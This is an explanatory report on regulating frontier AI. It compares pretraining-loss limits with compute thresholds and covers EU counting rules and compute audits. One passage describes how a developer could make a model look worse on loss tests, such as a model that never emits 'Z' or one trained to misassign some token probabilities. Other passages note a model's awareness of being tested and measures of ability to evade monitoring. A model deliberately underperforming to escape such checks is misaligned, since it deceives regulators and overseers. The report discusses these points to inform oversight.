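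Ivanov estimates that open-weight models improve about half as fast at a fixed loss, based on 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. If closed models behave the same way, freezing loss would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov says "at most" because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Ivanov does not treat the result as an argument against the proposal, and halving the speed may still be worth doing.

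Kaplan lists that shift of effort as another drawback. If companies are not allowed to improve pretraining, they have a reason to scale up reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning can, for example, reward a model for cheating on a task. The remaining drawback is that a developer can change a model's loss by altering how it trains the model or formats the test.

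Kaplan would instead track several measures together: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data on these with OpenAI and others, and to keep working with outside evaluators who audit developers. These measures are closer to the dangers both companies want to avoid, but they are harder to turn into a single limit, because a model might exceed the limit on one and stay well within it on the other two, and somebody would have to decide which should count. oaoage reports that Kaplan describes the evidence so far as preliminary and circumstantial, and says there is no firm science of alignment yet.

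### Comparing one company with another

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published loss curves, but nobody can use them to tell which company's models predict better, because each company tests on its own code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's advice to compare the curves' shapes and ignore their heights.

Part of the problem is the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose two companies test their models on the same 1,000 bytes of code, and both models assign it the same probability, for a total loss of 200. The first company's tokenizer splits the code into 250 tokens and the second's into 320, so the first model's loss per token is 0.8 and the second's is 0.625.

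| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss on the passage | 200 | 200 |
| Tokens | 250 | 320 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.625 |
| Loss per byte | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Under a limit of 0.70 per token, the second company would be in breach and the first would comply easily, although their models predict the code equally well. Davidmanheim expects Anthropic to be in the second company's position, because it uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens removes the difference, since the passage is 1,000 bytes long however a company splits it up. Several OpenAI employees responded to the criticism by saying that this adjustment would be easy. Part of Davidmanheim's complaint is that it is bad manners for a company that wants a common rule to leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

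Normalising by bytes does not correct for differences in the test text. One company's code may be more repetitive than another's, or more like the public code that every model trains on. Comparing losses across companies therefore requires a shared dataset, which Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could put together fairly easily. The third party would have to keep it out of every company's training data, either by guarding it or by regularly replacing it with recent text. Ivanov used recent text, all of it from after the 19 models' training data ended, and adjusted for the tokenizers. Losses on single datasets agreed less closely than losses on mixtures, which is a reason to build a shared test from several kinds of text.

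Ivanov could do this without anyone's permission because the pretrained versions of those models were available to download. For a closed model, an outsider would need access to the pretrained version, which the company may never release. The version that customers use has been through post-training, and its loss can be quite different.

### Gaming and unused research

A company trying to stay within a limit on loss would want its model to look worse than it is, which is much easier than making it look better. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to every token containing that letter.

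A less obvious version of the trick would still work. Suppose a model's true loss is 0.65, and the developer trains it to give the correct token a probability of one in a million in 1% of cases. Each of those tokens then has a loss of 13.8, which raises the average to about 0.78. A limit that applies to models with a loss below 0.70 would then miss this model, even though its true loss is low enough to be covered.

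Auditors could look for tricks like this by reading the training code and data, or by giving the model a little extra training to see whether its loss quickly drops. Larsen and colleagues expect these checks to catch flagrant cases, but are less sure about honest changes that have the same effect, such as using a new tokenizer or training a model to predict several tokens at once. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most other plausible measures, unless a company deliberately sabotages its score on a particular dataset.

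Larsen and colleagues' other main worry is that, while the limit held, researchers could keep finding better ways to pretrain models without using them in a large run. If the limit were lifted, or if a company broke it, a company could apply all of these methods at once and return to something close to the old trend. A rival or a foreign government could also steal the unused methods. If gw is right about Spud, OpenAI's experience with it shows how quickly loss can fall when a company applies saved-up research.

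They conclude that the proposal would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing AI down. They assessed a simple version, in which companies would train no models with lower loss for at least the next few months. They argue that a later burst of progress would make the pause harmful only if the burst's harm outweighed the benefit of the time gained, and that companies could prevent the burst by lifting the limit gradually. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods. They also think post-training alone may already be enough to turn existing pretrained models into an AI researcher better than any human, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

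Another question is when to lift the limit. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to continue, and that anyone is unlikely to find a way soon. A new monitoring method might formally meet the milestone before anyone could show that it worked on a model more capable than those used to develop it.

### A voluntary limit and a legal one

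Pachocki proposes a voluntary industry standard. According to The Rupture Brief, neither his essay nor a later one by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman names an outside body to verify compliance. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, connects the idea to the White House Accord, in which AI companies agreed to establish standards and best practices for safety. Larsen and colleagues support the idea only if a reasonable third party judges whether companies comply. Without one, each company would report a score it had calculated on its own code.

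None of the American laws or bills described above uses loss. The EU's AI Act comes closest, since the Commission can classify a model using suitable technical tools, and a loss test might qualify as one. But developers may still train and sell a model that carries duties under the Act, whereas Pachocki's limit would stop them from training it. Heim and Koessler's rule that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties would count against a law that stops training based on loss alone.

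Pretraining loss would be better suited to a lighter duty, such as notification. A statute could require a developer to notify the regulator when it expects its next model to fall below a certain loss per byte on an official dataset. Because scaling laws let developers predict loss from small training runs, a developer could give notice before the main run began, as it can with compute. A loss threshold would also not become easier to avoid as training methods improved, as a fixed compute threshold does.

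A statute that set a limit on pretraining loss would have to specify the dataset, the unit of loss and who may run the test, and say how to treat models that do not learn by predicting the next token. It would also need a separate rule for specialised models. A model trained on protein sequences has no meaningful loss on computer code, so a limit based on code would not cover it, however dangerous it was.

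## How closely training compute still tracks capability

In July 2024, no model in use had reached the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that lawmakers were mistaken to rely on such thresholds, because the relationship between compute and risk was "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

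Hooker's main evidence was that small models kept beating much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, did better than Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best scores by models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker credited cleaner training data, better fine-tuning and techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, most of which add little to training compute. A new architecture could change the relationship between compute and capability again, as the transformer had done for language models. Nobody had justified choosing a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations over some other number, because nobody could reliably predict which abilities would appear at which scale.

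These comparisons use parameter counts, but the laws set thresholds in operations. Falcon has 22.5 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, so training Llama would have taken the same compute if it had used 22.5 times as much text as Falcon did. Some of the improvement on the leaderboard probably came from developers training small models for longer, and a compute threshold accounts for the longer training.

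Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, an AI developer with a stake in the rules. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper based on the essay, contrasts compute with birth weight, which doctors use to identify infants at risk. Cohere argues that the link between compute and harm is neither direct nor well established, unlike the link between low birth weight and harm.

Heim and Koessler, who wanted to use compute only as a first filter, replied that Hooker's essay "lacks nuance" about the purpose of thresholds. Epoch AI criticized how laws count compute but expected new capabilities to appear first "at the top of compute spend".

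Hooker and these defenders are partly arguing about different claims, any of which could be true while the others are false. One is that more compute produces a more capable model if the methods stay the same. Another is that a fixed amount of compute, such as 10²⁶ operations, corresponds to about the same capability year after year. People also use "compute tracks capability" to mean that the most capable models are the ones trained with the most compute.

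### Compute with the methods held fixed

In the 2020 scaling laws, compute predicted loss well for one family of models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) tests whether compute also predicts what models can do after post-training. The researchers compared pretraining compute with scores on benchmarks that include hard mathematics, graduate-level science and instruction following. For each amount of compute, they estimated a ceiling, which is a score that only the best few models trained with that amount reach.

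The ceiling on capability rises with the logarithm of training compute and then levels off, in an S-shaped curve. Models trained with similar amounts of compute still vary widely in capability below that ceiling.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ceiling on a test score is 40% for models trained with 10²⁴ operations and 70% for models trained with 10²⁵. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations is very unlikely to score 70%. A model trained with 10²⁵ might score 70%, or only 30% if its developer used poor data. Compute is therefore more useful for ruling out a capability than for showing that a model has it, which makes it suitable as a first filter as long as the ceilings don't change.

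Studies that combine models from different years are harder to interpret. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a 2025 forum post, compares training compute with the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Ten times the compute was associated with tasks about five times as long. But Qwen2 72B, trained with about as much compute as GPT-3.5, could handle much longer tasks. According to the post, its fit cannot separate the effect of compute from that of better methods.

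The length of tasks AI can complete and the compute used in training both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so they would correlate whether or not one caused the other. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) addresses this problem by assuming that spending on compute also speeds up the discovery of better methods, since researchers need chips for experiments. On that assumption, growth in task length is proportional to growth in compute. The paper's model therefore supports a link between compute and progress across the field, but provides little evidence on whether the number of operations used to train a particular model indicates its ability.

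Capability also differs from risk, even within one generation of models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports how four Claude models, post-trained together, scored on an automated test for misaligned behaviour. Scores improved as the pretrained model got larger and stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. Jared Kaplan treats this as preliminary evidence, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested. If the result holds up, more compute can increase what a model could do for an attacker while making the model better behaved.

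### Algorithmic efficiency

The ceiling moves when developers find better methods. Ho and colleagues, whose capability index places models and benchmarks on one scale, also used the index to estimate how fast this happens. The relationship they fitted can be written as

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. For the Llama 2 family, for example, k is 0.20 and Δb is 0.26, so the yearly gain is e^1.3, or about 3.7.

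They estimate a gain of about sixfold a year, but the result depends heavily on which family of Llama models supplies the value of k. The last column below, calculated from their estimates, shows how much compute a developer would need, after three years of progress at each rate, to match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations.

| Model family used for k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly efficiency gain (95% interval) | Compute needed after three years |
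|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2 to 10) | 8 × 10²³ |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1 to 10) | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7 to 50) | 1.3 × 10²² |

The lowest k goes with the highest gain because, if compute adds little capability, more of the progress in the formula must come from better methods. The intervals are very wide, with one starting at no gain and another reaching a fiftyfold gain.

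President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 a little over three years ago. If the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen sixfold a year since then, a model that would have needed 10²⁶ operations when he signed the order would now need less than 5 × 10²³, a reduction of more than 216-fold. Even at fourfold a year, the reduction would be more than 64-fold. So a fixed number of operations does not correspond to the same capability over time, even if the exact rate is uncertain.

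Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of this analysis because a distilled model's training compute accounts for only part of its capability. They also warn that efficiency may improve faster at 10²⁵ operations than at 10²¹. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design saves only about 10% of the compute in a training run of 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. In that case, small experiments would understate progress near the legal thresholds, and a small developer would gain less from a new method than a large developer would.

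The estimate also depends on which models researchers choose as the standard to match. *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, another forum post, gives a far higher figure for how fast the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability falls. A commenter objects that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drive the result. Many people believe their developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could match them with much less compute without any major discovery. This is a good objection to using 60 as a measure of scientific progress, but it matters less for a regulator, because a capability that a wasteful developer reached above the threshold can still be reached by a model below it a year later.

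The cost of using models has fallen quickly too. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that reaching a given benchmark score gets about 13 times cheaper each year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop and much faster than the average. These figures cannot be converted into a saving in training compute, because they measure the cost of running a model and part of the fall may come from cheaper chips. But a smaller model is cheaper both to run and to train on a given text, so some of the fall probably comes from the same improvements in method that reduce training compute.

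*My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 forum post, attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress to better algorithms. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a similar share. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, efficiency contributes about 56% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

### Reinforcement learning

Epoch AI sees changes in the training process as a harder problem for lawmakers than more efficient pretraining, which they could address by lowering their thresholds from time to time. An operation in one stage of training can add much more capability than an operation in another. Developers also use compute in ways that the usual count leaves out, and a model's abilities in use depend on more than its training. These differences mattered less when the EU drafted the AI Act, because pretraining then accounted for 90% to 99% of training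 compute.

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, showed how much a small amount of extra training could improve a model's capability. Epoch AI compares o1 with GPT-4o, which it believes was o1's starting point. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and from 50% to 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI thinks that the additional reasoning training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, and that using the same compute for more pretraining would have changed the scores very little.

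Ho and colleagues' formula implies that closing the gap of 0.51 between GPT-4o and o1 (high) on their scale through pretraining alone would take 13 to 70 times as much compute, depending on which of their three values of k is used. This estimate is rough, because the values come from Meta's models and o1 also reasons at length before it answers. Even so, the gain came with a 10% increase in the operation count, and would otherwise have needed at least a tenfold increase.

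DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner example because the same model was tested before and after reinforcement learning. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 training steps, which took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

Later results point the same way. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index grew about 90% faster from April 2024 onwards. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, though the timing does not prove that they caused it. The figures Anthropic published in December 2026 offer more direct evidence. According to 机器之心, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, released two months apart, had nearly the same pretraining loss, 0.250 and 0.248. Pretraining can therefore explain little of the difference between their scores on Anthropic's capability index, which were 169.9 for Fable 5 and 174.6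 for Fable 5.1.

Reinforcement learning may make training compute a less misleading measure of capability as developers devote more compute to it. Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- or fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that started at 10% of pretraining compute would overtake pretraining within about six months. A full count of operations would then include most of what made the model capable. Thresholds most easily missed a large capability gain when the training step that produced it used little compute. The most post-training compute that Heim and Koessler knew of in 2024 was about 14% of pretraining compute, which helps explain why they were willing to ignore post-training.

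### Distillation and synthetic data

Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model, which kept 97% of the performance of its larger teacher model with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher and to generate the predictions that DistilBERT learned to imitate.

Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and then a student model with 5 × 10²⁴. If the law counts only the student's training, the student falls below both the American and the European thresholds, even though it may have most of the teacher's skill. Counting the teacher's compute as well would put the student above both, but one teacher may have twenty students, some of them tiny, and all of them would then look like frontier models.

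Synthetic data raises the same problem in a milder form. GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote much of the training material for the small model phi-4, and Epoch AI estimates that generating it took about a quarter of phi-4's pretraining compute. Executive Order 14110, unlike the AI Act, did not count this compute. Newer methods are harder to classify. The developer of Kimi K2 used models to create practice environments for reinforcement learning, including tools, tasks and marking schemes. Other developers train separate reward models to judge a model's answers. OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models for a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the usual count leaves out their compute.

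Distillation shows that a capability that took a lot of compute to create can be copied with little. It does not show that frontier capability now takes little compute to create, since somebody still had to train the teacher model. A regulator using a compute threshold can therefore detect the first model with a dangerous ability and still miss the copies.

### Inference compute and tools

Developers and users can also improve a model after training ends, for example by letting it try a problem several times. If a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts, and someone can recognise a correct answer, ten independent attempts will produce at least one success 89% of the time. The nine extra attempts add to the compute used to run the model but not to its training compute.

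Tools can also make a model more capable. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o3 did significantly better on tests when it could use tools, and cites Claude Code as a product that makes the same model a far better programmer. Hooker points out that a model can also search for information it never learned, or read whole books and sensitive biological data supplied by the user. Fine-tuning can also improve someone else's model, and typically takes less than 1% of pretraining compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

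Hooker cites the same estimate as Heim and Koessler, that such improvements can be worth 5 to 20 times the training compute. On that estimate, a model trained with between 5 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ operations could perform like an unimproved model trained with 10²⁶. Hooker concludes that the threshold is close to meaningless, while Heim and Koessler see a reason to test the models that exceed it.

If every developer adds the same tools and allows the same number of attempts, all models get better and their ranking may hardly change. A regulator could then still use training compute to identify the strongest models, although a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would be more capable than before. The ranking changes if someone spends heavily on running a small model while others spend little on running a large one. This money must be spent again for each task, so the approach is more practical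 for an attacker who needs one difficult answer than for one who needs a million.

### Frontier models below 10²⁶ operations

Outsiders could only guess how these effects combined in a leading developer's models until December 2026, when Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably less. The disclosure showed that public estimates had been too high.

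The forum post *model size scaling in 2023 2031* had put a model that was probably Claude Mythos 5 at 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations. After the disclosure, the forum user Vladimir Nesov used 3 × 10²⁶ as a working figure for the related model Fable 5 and thought Opus 5.5 might also be above 10²⁶. Anthropic has not said which of its models are above 10²⁶.

Kaplan also thinks, 机器之心 reports, that as research becomes more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶ operations, even if it placed no limits on the pace of its own research. This prediction matters more for the law than the figures do, because if Kaplan is right, a company could have some of the world's best models without ever becoming a frontier developer under California's SB 53. It would then have none of the law's duties, including incident reporting.

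Gaps in the law's coverage have already caused controversy. IT之家 reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish blames reliance on this threshold alone for leaving an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 had not covered a hack involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, the senator who introduced SB 1047, called that a mistake.

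Anthropic backed 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do, though it cannot confirm this without their figures. At Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate, about 15 months of progress would offset a tenfold cut in the threshold. The disclosure is less of a problem for the EU's AI Act, which already uses 10²⁵ as a presumption and lets the Commission designate models below it.

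How closely training compute tracks capability also affects proposals for international agreements that would slow AI development by monitoring large groups of chips. One proposal, Plan A, would make new training methods public, on the assumption that anyone with enough chips to exploit them would be monitored. backslashN worries that unmonitored chips may soon be enough to do this. Nesov is less concerned, arguing that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and the methods found since then are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ operations, and matching a later model would take more.

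### Whether the most capable models use the most compute

The claim that the most capable models are also the ones with the most training compute is only partly true. It seems roughly true of models that one company offers at the same time. For example, Fable 5.2 is built on a larger pretrained model than Opus 5.5 and scores slightly higher on Anthropic's index, 179.4 to 177.4. The claim can be badly wrong for models built with different methods. On Ho and colleagues' scale, o1-mini scored slightly higher than the much larger GPT-4.5. Comparisons between companies are also uncertain, because one developer may get far more capability than another from the same number of operations.

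The claim that compute tracks capability is stronger for a company's total compute than for a single training run. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Whitfill and colleagues also link compute to research in their model. A developer can therefore need an enormous number of chips to discover a method that lets it train its best model with relatively few operations. Epoch AI expects new capabilities to appear "at the top of compute spend." That may be right about companies even if it is wrong about single training runs, which the thresholds measure.

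Hooker was right that a fixed compute threshold would not keep corresponding to the same level of capability, and the evidence for this is much stronger now than in 2024. But Hooker's broader claim that the relationship between compute and capability is too unstable to be useful goes too far. Heim and Koessler were right that when methods are similar, a model trained with very little compute is still unlikely to be among the best, though compute has weakened as a filter faster than they expected.

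### Data that would settle the dispute

A regulator choosing a threshold needs to know what share of the most capable models would be above it. Suppose researchers identified the 20 most capable models released in a six-month period. If 18 of them had used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, the American thresholds would still work well. If only eight had, the thresholds would miss most of the models they were meant to cover, even if compute predicted capability well on average.

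Nobody outside the companies can measure how closely training compute tracks capability for 2026. IT之家 notes that AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, and even Anthropic has published a statement about "most" of its models instead of a figure for each. A useful dataset would list the number of operations used for pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and identify any teacher model and its compute. It would also need results from tests run with the same tools and the same number of attempts. Anthropic's published index scores do not meet that standard across companies, because Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one.

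The data should include models from small developers as well as leading ones, because a list of famous models cannot show how often an obscure model trained with 10²⁴ operations has a dangerous skill. The tests would also have to cover the harms the law is meant to prevent.

Separating the effect of better methods from that of greater scale would take an experiment. Developers could train models with 2023 and 2026 methods at several amounts of compute and compare the results. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a pair of runs at 10²⁵ operations, one with each set of methods, would cost about $14 million. Pairs at 10²² and 10²³ would add little to the cost, and the three pairs together would show whether the advantage of newer methods grows as training compute approaches the legal thresholds.

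## Whether outsiders can check a compute figure

Heim and Koessler gave training compute their top score for being checkable by outsiders, and much of the case for compute thresholds depends on that score. The score is justified only if the law defines which operations count, the developer can add them up, and someone else can confirm the total. The European Union has a fairly detailed definition, and developers can estimate their own totals well enough, but independent confirmation is much harder to get.

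### Which operations count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the fullest counting rules, both general and specific. In general, a provider checking its model against the threshold of 10²⁵ operations should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

| Activity | Counts towards 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| Any training that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
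| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer discards | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters went into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training separate reward models | No |
| Tests and red-teaming that do not improve the model | No |
| Research that helps only through what people learn from it | No |

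These rules settle some questions that earlier ones left open. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found it unclear whether Executive Order 14110 counted fine-tuning. They recommended counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, because they saw a statistically significant gain in performance from about that point. They also noted that neither the order nor the AI Act explained how to count a model built from an earlier one that was below the threshold. The Commission counts the earlier model's training if the new model reuses its parameters, but not if the new model only learns to imitate its output.

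The compute used to generate synthetic data can put a model over the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The 6 × N × D rule gives 9.0 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the European threshold of 10²⁵. One trillion of those tokens are private synthetic text. To produce them, the developer generated three trillion tokens with a 400-billion-parameter model and kept the best third. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating all the text took 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹²), or 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Counting those operations would bring the total to 1.14 × 10²⁵, above the threshold.

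| What the developer counts | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Training only | 9.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Training and the synthetic text it kept | 9.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Training and all the synthetic text it generated | 1.14 × 10²⁵ |

The Commission asks for the last total, so this model is above the threshold. If the synthetic text were public, the developer could leave out the compute used to generate it, and the total would be 9.0 × 10²⁴ again. The Commission makes this exception because public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

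Some of the rules depend on why a developer ran a computation. When a model answers a thousand questions, the operations count toward the compute figure if the developer privately trains on the answers, but not if the developer only grades them to evaluate the model.

The one-third rule for companies that modify someone else's model depends on the original model's training compute, which they may not know. If they cannot estimate it either, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models. If Meta had kept the compute for Llama 3.1 405B secret, a company that modified the model and could not estimate the figure would become a provider at about a quarter of the usual 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

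California's SB 53 is much less detailed. It counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The definition does not mention synthetic data or a permitted margin of error. If the model in the example had used ten times as much compute, training it would have taken 9.0 × 10²⁵ operations and generating its synthetic text 2.4 × 10²⁵. Its developer could argue that the model was below California's threshold of 10²⁶, though the European method would put it above.

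### How developers estimate the total

The Commission accepts estimates based on either the hardware or the model's architecture. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by how long they ran and the speed they achieved. In one Commission example, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. At a rated speed of 300 trillion operations per second and an assumed 50% utilisation, that is about 10²³ operations. The architecture method multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. For large language models that use all their parameters for every token, the 6 × N × D rule is a good approximation. All floating-point operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision.

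A provider may use any method that it believes is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. A provider that honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations could therefore have used as many as 1.04 × 10²⁵, and one that reports 1.4 × 10²⁵ could have used as few as 9.8 × 10²⁴. An error of this size corresponds to little difference in capability, since 30% more compute lowers loss by only about 1.3% on the 2020 scaling curve. It can change a model's legal status only if the model's compute is close to the threshold.

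Providers have to make their first estimate before the main pretraining run and keep checking the total throughout the model's life. If they expect to cross the threshold, they must send the Commission a figure and explain how they arrived at it.

Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that AI companies know how much compute they used to train each model and could publish the figure right away. Competition is the main reason they don't. According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish accepts that disclosing Anthropic's compute hurts the company competitively, but thinks the subject has become too important to keep secret.

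### What outsiders can see

Suppose the developer in the example rented 10,000 H100 chips for 26 days, and the cloud company gives a regulator its record of the rental. An H100 has a rated speed of 989 trillion operations per second, so the chips could have performed at most 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If they averaged 40% of their rated speed, they performed about 9 × 10²⁴, and at 50% they performed about 1.1 × 10²⁵. The regulator could estimate the size of the run from the rental record alone, but could not tell whether it crossed the European threshold.

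Some of the largest developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI, typically get their computing power from their parent companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A regulator checking one of their figures would have to rely on records from the same corporate group rather than from an independent cloud company.

A chip inventory can show that a company is too small to have crossed a threshold. A thousand H100s running at their rated speed for six months could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, so a company with no other chips could not have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations in that time. For the largest companies, the maximum possible compute is too high to show whether a particular model crossed the threshold. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's bill for computing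 and related infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, that would pay for about 140 training runs of 10²⁶ operations, yet most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

Power data can show that a data centre is running and roughly how busy it is. The 10,000 chips in the example would draw up to about 7 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. But chips also use a lot of power when running models for customers, so a high reading does not prove that anyone is training a model.

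Training logs are much more informative because they can record the model's size, the number of tokens and the speed the chips achieved, which lets an auditor estimate the total by both methods. If the token count implies 9 × 10²⁴ operations but the chips performed 1.3 × 10²⁵, the auditor can ask what the other 4 × 10²⁴ were for. Because the developer produces the logs, the auditor also needs to compare them with other records or rerun parts of the training to see whether the results match. Even accurate logs of one run cannot show that the developer has disclosed every run.

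Outsiders can also learn very little from rental records, inventories and power data about what a computation was for. A chip does much the same work whether a model is serving a customer, being tested or generating training data. The developer might not decide to train on text the model generated until months later, so even a complete log made at the time could fail to show whether the computation contributed to training.

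The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things people can verify now or in the near future. Its suggested measurements include operations per second, memory and the connections between devices. These measurements show what a group of chips can do, but a threshold depends on how many operations were used to train a particular model.

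Outsiders without access to a developer's records have made large errors. McCandlish says people generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports estimates from about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ for a large xAI training run, and considers the higher figure dubious. A tenfold range is far too wide for enforcing a threshold at 10²⁶.

### Auditing everything the chips do

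An auditor who wants to rule out a missing training run has to account for all of a company's computing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to do this. The proposal is meant to let a company prove that it has slowed its research, but the records it relies on could also help an auditor check the compute used for one model.

The company would log every job, or workload, that its chips run. For research jobs, the log would include the job's owner, the chips it used and for how long, its code and data, and any other jobs it started. For jobs in which a model produces text, the log would also show whether the output was later used in training. This would help an auditor apply the Commission's rule on synthetic data.

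Staff and AI systems would then sort the jobs by purpose and convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. In Dean and Larsen's example, 64% of a company's compute goes to research that improves capabilities, 19% goes to serving customers, and 7% sits idle. Most of the rest goes to safeguards and other research. The company would publish these shares, perhaps every two weeks. It would include an estimated error rate and descriptions of a random sample of the projects it classified as unrelated to capabilities. An independent auditor would check the disclosure.

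Dean and Larsen suggest starting with the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires and moving as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures. They think liability would make a chief executive and board want to be very sure the numbers were right, which would also encourage internal checks.

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version of their proposed audit is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to look for ways around it. Its main weaknesses are unrecorded computing and research that the company misclassifies. They argue that additional measures could limit the audit's error to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to mislead it. They published the proposal quickly and say they are not very confident in any given detail.

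An error of 6% might be acceptable for their purpose. In their example, a company that agrees to slow down cuts the share of its compute that contributes to capabilities from 66% to 20%, and an audit could detect a change that large. An audit with that error would be less reliable for enforcing a threshold. Six percent of Anthropic's total compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 would be nearly $600 million, enough for about eight training runs of 10²⁶ operations at 2024 prices. An auditor would still need to trace the jobs behind each model.

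Sorting jobs by purpose also requires a definition of each purpose. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) point out that treating all of an AI company's work as capabilities research would be simple and hard to evade. But a limit defined this way would also restrict safety research and service to customers. They propose a narrower definition that leans towards counting too much, and they accept that no definition can perfectly identify which work will improve capabilities.

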